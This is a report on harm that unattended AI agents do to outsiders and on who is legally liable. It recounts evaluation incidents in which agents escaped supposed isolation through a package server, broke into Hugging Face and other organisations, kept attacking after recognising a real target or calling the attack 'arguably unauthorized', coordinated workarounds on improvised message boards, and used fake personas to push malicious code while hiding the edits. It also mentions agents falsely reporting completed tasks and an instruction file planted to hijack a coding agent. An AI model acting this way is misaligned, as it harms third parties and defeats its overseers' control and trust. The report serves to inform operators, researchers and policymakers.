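An unattended agent can harm outsiders in three main situations. The operator's systems may hold outsiders' data, as PocketOS's did. The agent may have a network route to their systems. Or it may be able to send or publish something they read or install, such as an email, a code change or a software package.

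### What a backup can't do for an outsider

Suppose the shop publishes some of its code as a package. At 3 a.m. the agent releases a faulty version, and another company's server installs it ten minutes later. In the morning, the programmer restores her project from a snapshot and withdraws the package, but the other company's server has already run the faulty code. She has no earlier snapshot of that server and no right to change it, and she may not know that the company exists.

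Backups help outsiders whose data the operator holds, such as the rental firms, but those outsiders have to wait for someone else to run the recovery.

Outsiders also can't choose the agent's permission mode, limit its credentials or stop it. They can defend their own systems, but they may not know that they need to. Rollback can make this worse if restoring a snapshot deletes the agent's container along with its logs, because the operator may lose the only record of whose systems the agent touched. Operators can avoid this by copying the logs elsewhere before restoring anything.

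### Isolation that nobody checked

The most detailed reports of harm to outsiders come from tests of how well AI models can hack, not from coding work. Developers and their partners run these tests with some of a model's usual safeguards switched off. In a capture-the-flag test, the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The machine is supposed to be a fictional target on a closed network.

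Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company noticed at the time. Anthropic found out in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them.

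| Model | How the test reached real systems | Effect on outsiders | Whether the model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | No, although in all four runs it recognised that the system was real |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into one company | No, it concluded that it was still in a simulation |
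| An internal research model, one run | Claude couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour after it went online. The company that lost credentials was a security firm whose scanner routinely installs new packages to look for malware. Claude hadn't targeted the company or known it existed. An operator can't list in advance everyone who might be harmed by something an agent publishes.

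The false statement in the prompt probably made the harm more likely. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then decided it was not on the real internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A programmer can mislead a coding agent in the same way. If she writes "this is only staging" but the agent's credential also works in production, the agent has a reason to be less careful with the live system.

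Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models. This description favours the company, and its own account supports only part of it. The open connection was a human mistake, but Opus 4.7 kept attacking after identifying its target as a real company. Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warns against concluding much from three different tests.

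Irregular also tested OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment gave those models internet access too. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that one model attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name.

Google may have had a similar problem. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report mainly about another incident, mentions that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May 2026. The report doesn't explain what failed, so it is weak evidence. It also calls the case the first known of its kind, but Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April.

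Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have revealed the mistake. An operator can do a simple version of this check by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before starting the agent. That would catch an open connection but not a flaw in a service the sandbox is allowed to use.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the package server

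OpenAI had blocked its test agents from reaching the internet directly. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could install software from an internal package server, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. The agents exploited flaws in the server to get online. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

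This matters for coding agents because most of them also need to install packages. An operator who closes every other connection will often leave the one used for installing packages open.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took production credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services to store files and relay requests. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

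#### Impossible tasks and agents that kept going

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on the package server. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack.

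Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got the flag, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't help them.

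Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then gave reaching the goal as a reason to continue. Neither investigation found that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, but the company had to replace the stolen credentials whatever the motive.

#### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

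| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people who handled the July incident didn't grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were misusing the package server | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
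| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, removed credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents were online again the next day |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked and people looked at the result, but the run continued. An alert protects outsiders only if somebody stops the agent in response. The July repairs failed because they closed only the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, and the agents found others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

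Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By the time it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

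The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions was noted. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May comes from OpenAI's own report, which they didn't verify.

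### Open internet access with the checks off

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

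In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, then used accounts in the names of several invented people to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

The same agent also sent real people files and messages, some with harmful contents. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no harm resulted, but outsiders had to spend time protecting themselves from a test they knew nothing about. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

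Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't a reliable comparison, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left behind public messages and accounts, which later agents found and reused. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity that one agent had started.

AISI identifies several causes:

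- Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had the right instructions.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had thought that the models' safety training made this unnecessary.
- AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and hadn't reconsidered that decision quickly enough for newer ones.
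- No monitoring was designed to watch these runs as they happened.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. A filter on the agents' outgoing traffic could have blocked some of the actions without anyone having to notice them first.

According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The answer matters for judging the model but much less for judging the setup, because the maintainer received the same malicious code either way.

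### Outsiders who learned months later

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Claude broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three organisations on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July.

The Australian government had to wait longer. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, based on documents that a minister released on 23 November 2026.

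| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
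| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Other reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before sending the email. During that time, the weakness remained, and someone with worse intentions could have found it.

Both OpenAI and the government described the damage as minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In September, the deputy prime minister said that the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared normal. But according to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian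 Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice in future. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

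That admission makes it hard to judge how common such breaches are. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The review searching for these incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing over $500,000 a day. Ten days later, the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to find or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

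Most operators couldn't afford such a search, but they can record each outside system the agent contacts while it runs. This costs little and gives them a list of people to warn.

Outsiders sometimes have to deal with the damage before anyone tells them where it came from. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used a German community site, DseWiki, as a message board. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, so researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The company apparently didn't disclose the episode.

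A case involving RubyGems, a public package registry for the Ruby programming language, is similarly uncertain. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes a report linking OpenAI's agents to more than 2,000 packages published there in May. The campaign also ran code on the servers of RubyDoc, a documentation site.

### Everyday coding work

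Outside laboratories, the only harm may be lost time. An agent can write a plausible code change in minutes and send it to a project whose maintainers never asked for it. Someone then has to review it, even if it passes the project's tests. If an agent sends 30 changes in a night and each takes 20 minutes to review, other people spend ten hours reviewing them. The operator can withdraw the changes later, but this doesn't recover the time already spent.

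An agent with permission to publish can also harm a person's reputation. In February 2026, one published a post attacking a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Publishing such a post is irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's classes. Neither a test suite nor a sandbox that lets the agent post to the site would stop it. Preventing it requires either giving the agent no account that can post publicly or having a person read each post first.

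In other cases, the operator is the first victim. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports two such cases from October. The security company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was designed to make Codex install a malicious package. A week later, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It affected only people who installed or updated the extension there during that time. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were safe.

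Attacks like these can spread to outsiders through the operator's credentials. Suppose the shop's programmer maintains a small package that other companies use, and her agent can publish new versions. An attacker who takes control of the agent overnight can publish malicious code under her name. Claude's malicious package reached 15 systems in an hour, although it was new and nobody had a reason to trust it. An update to a package that people already use could spread much faster. Keeping the publishing credential out of unattended runs would block this route, though the attacker could still damage the shop's own files.

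### How far the tests apply to everyday coding

The agents in the hacking tests had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards of released products. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model trained to be unusually persistent. A coding agent fixing a payment button differs in all three respects. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the safeguards in their released products would have blocked or detected what happened, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

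These statements deserve some weight, but neither company describes an experiment that repeated the incidents with the safeguards on. The lack of reports from ordinary use is also weak evidence, because many of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything.

The tests don't provide a rate for coding work either. Anthropic found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten out of 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI's consists of runs of very hard hacking tasks in which agents certainly had it. Neither set resembles runs in which an agent fixes bugs with a limited network connection.

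The incidents that began with ordinary tasks are more informative. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was looking up medical spending. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to get around the network restrictions. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had it. That note was the first entry on the message board.

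Nobody had asked these agents to hack anything, but when they ran into an obstacle, they looked for a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS did. They were unreleased models without the usual safeguards, so their behavior doesn't show how often a released coding agent would do the same. Coding agents often run into missing files and failed logins. An agent that has permission to stop and report the problem has less reason to look for a workaround that involves someone else's system.

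The human mistakes are the most directly relevant to other uses of agents, because they didn't depend on the model or the task. Anthropic and Irregular believed that a network was closed and didn't check. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, and its staff let a run continue after an alert. The shop's programmer could make any of these mistakes on the night she leaves her agent to fix the payment button.

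## Who answers for the damage: law, contracts and project rules

When an agent destroys someone's data, the victim can't sue the agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties of its own. The victim has to connect the damage to a person or a company. The law offers several ways to do this, and a claim over the same deletion can succeed under one and fail under another. The details also vary between countries.

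### Negligence: a lack of reasonable care

A claimant who alleges negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*, reporting on a discussion held by the Congressional Internet Caucus).

The American judge Learned Hand put the test for precautions into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

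B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the shop's agent has a 0.5% chance per year of deleting the order database, and the loss would be £80,000. The expected loss is £400 a year. Replacing the powerful password with a scoped credential takes an hour and costs £60, so leaving the password in place is careless. Paying someone £30 an hour to watch the agent for eight hours on 250 nights would cost £60,000, so leaving the agent unwatched isn't careless by this test. The figures are invented, and courts seldom calculate so exactly, but they explain why a claimant would probably do better to attack the shop's credentials than the absence of a night watch.

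The harm must also be foreseeable. Operators and vendors have published cases of coding agents searching unrelated files for a token, so an operator's argument that nobody expected this is much weaker now than it would have been in 2024.

Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as a day's missed sales, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Courts disagree on whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

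### California's ban on blaming the AI

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, state law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) removes one possible defense to such claims. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the statute's wording is broad enough to cover coding agents too.

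The ban took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to the AI law database AGORA, about the fault of others.

The shop can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The claimant can answer that argument with evidence from the vendor's warnings, published incidents and the shop's own record of blocked actions.

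### Defective products and the new EU directive

Under product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Products on the market before the new rules apply stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

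A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Several parts of the directive seem to fit coding agents well:

- A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor can't rely only on a notice that its approval classifier makes mistakes.
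- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the directive gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A claimant could compare this to a programmer who approves her sixtieth permission prompt without reading it, though a court would have to accept the comparison.
- If the maker of a component, such as a language model, supplies a defective part, the victim can claim from that maker as well as from the maker of the finished product.

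The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose it, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. A vendor that has published its classifier's miss rate would struggle to use that defence for dangerous commands the classifier lets through.

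#### Lost business data isn't covered

The directive would not cover most of the losses described so far. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. Data used for professional purposes is excluded, even if the owner also uses it privately. Financial loss or a breach of privacy alone does not create a claim under the directive.

Suppose an agent wipes a freelancer's laptop. She can claim for her family photos, but not for her clients' files or for an address book she uses both at home and at work. If the photos also exist in a free backup, she may have no material loss to claim. The shop, as a company, can't claim for its deleted orders.

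Businesses might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, because it would have applied to companies as well as individuals. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so European businesses have to rely on contracts and national rules about fault.

### Agency law and the people behind the agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. A related rule makes employers answer for what employees do in the course of their work. If the shop's programmer carelessly gives the coding agent a production password, her employer is normally liable to the people she harms.

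A coding agent isn't a legal person, so it isn't an agent in this sense, but courts could still borrow the idea. Mukherjee and Chang recall that Roman law denied slaves legal personality but let creditors sue the master over a slave's business dealings. The master was liable in full if the slave acted on his orders, but if the slave was managing a fund the master had entrusted to him, the master was liable only up to its value.

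A modern limit on liability based on what the operator authorised would be hard to apply to credentials. At PocketOS, Crane never meant the agent to use the token with which it deleted his database, but he had left the token where the agent could read it. Employers can also argue that an employee acted far outside the job. If operators could argue the same about their agents, they would escape liability when an agent did something nobody wanted, which is when outsiders most need someone to pay.

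### Computer-misuse offences

If an agent breaks into someone's server, the person running it may not have committed a crime, even though a human hacker who did the same could go to prison. The main American and British hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and in Britain the offender must know that the access is unauthorised. A programmer who tells an agent to get into a competitor's database meets these tests, but one who asks it to fix a payment button and leaves it running overnight almost certainly doesn't, even if the agent breaks into a server while doing so.

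Participants in the panel Keith reported on warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law, though some statutes require only recklessness. If an alert during the night tells the programmer that her agent is scanning another company's network and she lets it continue, she can no longer say she didn't know.

A lawsuit in California may test how broadly this kind of law applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's law on unauthorised computer access. LASST argues that the company increased the risk by switching off some safeguards and continuing the tests after signs that the agents could get around their restrictions. It also argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Hugging Face didn't bring the case, so the court may have to decide whether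 an organisation whose own systems weren't attacked can sue.

Congress may change the test. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that has not become law. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the bill could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something.

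### What contracts move, and what they can't

Contracts settle many of these questions before any damage happens. If the shop has promised to deliver an order, it is bound by that promise whether it gives the work to a person or an agent, so it can't excuse a failure by saying that its agent deleted the address.

The shop's contract with its vendor usually makes the shop responsible for damage. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest builders of agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Claude Code users are similarly asked to accept responsibility before they turn off permission checks.

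Software contracts also commonly cap what the vendor must pay, often at the fees from the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a shop that pays £150 a month could recover at most £1,800 of its £80,000 loss, even if it proved the vendor was at fault. The operator should treat the rest as its own risk and check whether its insurance covers it.

These clauses bind only the parties to the contract, so a vendor can't use its terms with the shop to refuse a third party's claim. Under the EU directive, a maker also can't use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to an injured person, so a freelancer who clicked "accept" can still claim for the loss of her family photos.

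### Rulings and regulators so far

Few cases about damage by coding agents have reached the courts. The closest rulings concern text. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The fact that users can check the answers themselves did not excuse Google.

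A coding-agent vendor might similarly argue that the operator could have checked each command. But a search summary is Google's own publication, whereas a coding agent acts on the operator's instructions and with the operator's credentials. The German ruling therefore supports an outsider's claim against the operator more than an operator's claim against the vendor.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

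Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The request for marketing materials could matter to operators, because a company that advertises protection its product doesn't provide may be deceiving its customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. His statement isn't a finding, and the investigation doesn't determine who pays for any particular loss.

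### One deleted database, four possible defendants

Suppose an agent uses a token it found to delete a small company's production database, as happened at PocketOS. A car rental firm that relies on the company's booking software loses £8,000 of business over a weekend and wants someone to pay.

| Possible defendant | Strongest argument against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It promised a working service and left a powerful token where the agent could read it | Its contract may cap what the rental firm can claim |
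| Tool vendor | Its software let a destructive request through | It has no contract with the rental firm, and the loss is purely financial |
| Model developer | Its model proposed a deletion that nobody had asked for | It didn't choose the token, the files or the tool's safeguards |
| Infrastructure provider | It deleted the data and the backups at once, on a single request | The request carried a valid token |

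The operator is the easiest party to sue. The rental firm can rely on the contract without proving carelessness, and if it does have to prove it, the exposed token is good evidence. The infrastructure provider is the next easiest, because a delay before deletion is easy to add and would have prevented most of the loss. A claim against the model developer looks weakest, unless the claimant can show that the developer knew its model often did this and failed to warn anyone.

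The EU directive doesn't help, because the claimant is a business and the bookings are professional data. In California, AB 316 would stop the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the operator could still argue that the hosting company contributed to the loss. If a court put 70% of the fault on the operator and 30% on the hosting company, their shares would be £5,600 and £2,400.

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) discusses the PocketOS deletion and argues that responsibility should fall on whoever granted the authority and controlled the evidence. By that standard, the operator is responsible for leaving the token in the file, and the hosting company is also responsible if its page for creating tokens didn't make it obvious how much they could do.

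After paying the rental firm, the operator can try to recover the money from its suppliers. Its contracts with them cap how much it can recover, so the operator, the smallest of the four companies, may bear much of the loss.

### When the victim is a stranger

Suppose the shop's agent publishes a faulty version of a software package that deletes files on two computers. One belongs to a private person in Spain and held her family photos. The other is a company's server. Neither owner has a contract with the shop, so they can't sue it for breach of contract, but their claims also aren't limited by any liability cap in its terms.

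If the shop sells the package in the EU, the private owner has the stronger claim. The shop is the maker of a defective product and is liable for the loss of her photos even if it took reasonable care. She could also claim from the agent's vendor, but she would have to show that the agent was defective and that this caused her loss, which is much harder than showing that the package was defective.

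The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A shop that publishes free code alongside its business might dispute whether publishing it was commercial activity. If another company builds an exempt package into its own commercial product, that company, not the package's author, answers for the defect.

The company with the damaged server can't use the directive. It would have to prove negligence, including that the shop owed a duty to a company it had never heard of. But the shop could foresee that someone would install the package, because it published the package for people to install.

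Both strangers first have to find out who harmed them. Under the directive, a victim has three years to claim from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases the right to claim ends after ten years, even if she never found out. A small shop may be unable to pay. The panel described by Keith considered compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, but the loss of a box of photos is unlikely to qualify.

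### Does autonomy break the chain?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, he wrote, the usual grounds for holding its maker or operator responsible no longer apply.

Mukherjee and Chang show how this might happen with today's systems. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and too general to count as an order to copy. The user also couldn't supervise the agents, so a rule based on the power to supervise wouldn't make the user liable either. The developer can argue that it sells a general tool with many lawful uses.

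The example is persuasive for rules that depend on a deliberate act or on knowledge of the wrongdoing. It is less so for negligence, which depends on whether the user took reasonable precautions before starting the system. A user can be negligent without having known which file the system would copy or delete. Mukherjee and Chang propose closing the gap by treating a system's observable design as evidence about the people behind it. Its safety features, for instance, would indicate how much care they took. Courts could then divide the blame among developers, businesses and users.

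Others argue that people remain responsible for harm even when an AI system acts autonomously. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, traces harm through five layers of human decisions: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, summarises his argument that people can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if they couldn't predict the exact output. In the PocketOS case, anyone could have predicted that a token with full access was dangerous, though not the specific request that deleted the database.

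Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts responsibility on whoever receives an output and chooses to act on it. A language model only suggests a deletion, the agent software carries it out, and the hosting company's system accepts it, though each could have refused. Burgess gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility", but concedes that tracing a decision to any particular human may be impossible. He also thinks users who accept a tool's terms take on most of the risk of using it. The EU directive doesn't let makers shift their liability to an injured person in this way.

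Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal from a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, modeled on medieval English law on dogs. The group would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. A dangerous system with an owner, like a dangerous dog, would need closer regulation, and the owner would pay for the harm. Jordi Weinstock, a member of the group, warns that a single task can pass through thousands of agents, which would make it hard for any human to reconstruct who decided what.

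For an ordinary coding agent, those who deny that there is a responsibility gap have the better case, because it is usually easy to establish who started the run and who issued the credential. The gap grows when many agents share credentials and pass work to one another, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. But much of the gap in such cases is a lack of evidence, which better records could reduce.

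#### The reviewer who takes the blame

Tracing the damage to a human can also lead to the wrong person. When an automated system fails, the human nearest to the failure can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

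Permission prompts create this danger. Suppose the shop's manager makes the programmer approve 300 commands a day, and she approves the one that deletes the orders. The log will show her name next to the command, but her mistake was predictable, because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. A manager who knows this and still relies on her approval is at least partly responsible. Pull request review carries the same risk if one person has to read more agent-written code than anyone could check.

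### Project and company rules

Few maintainers will go to court over a bad patch, so open-source projects assign responsibility in advance. Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit a change. The project's rules don't let an AI agent add this line. A human has to review the agent's code, sign it under their own name and take responsibility for it.

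This gives maintainers someone to question and, if necessary, exclude. A signature doesn't prove that the person read the code carefully, and it won't compensate a company that the code harms. It also covers only the submitted change. If the agent harassed a maintainer or probed a server while it worked, the signature doesn't establish who is responsible for that.

A company can write rules that assign responsibility for every part of a run. For example, the engineer who starts the agent could be responsible for its task and settings, the reviewer for the code they approve, and the owner of each system for the credentials that give access to it. GitHub's rule that the requester's own approval doesn't count helps to ensure that the engineer and the reviewer are different people. A scheduled run also needs a named owner, because the engineer who set it up may have left the company by the time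 it goes wrong.

Project rules establish who must fix a problem and who must explain it. They don't bind outsiders, who can still sue the company even if its handbook makes the engineer responsible.

### The records these rules depend on

Assigning responsibility under a contract, the law or a project's rules requires evidence of what happened, and an agent's own summary isn't enough. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers interacted with agents over two weeks and tried to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted its report. Some agents also obeyed people who weren't their owners, so a record of who owned an agent wouldn't be enough to show who had prompted a harmful action.

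| Question in a dispute | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who caused the run or changed its course? | The account or event that started it, every instruction, and outside text the agent read |
| Who gave the agent its access? | The name of each credential, its permissions and the person who issued it |
| Which safeguards were on? | The permission mode, the software and model versions, and the classifier's decisions |
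| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, with its time and the reply from the outside service |
| Could a person have stopped it? | The prompts and alerts that person received, and how long they took to answer |
| Whom else did it affect? | The outside systems it contacted and anything it published |

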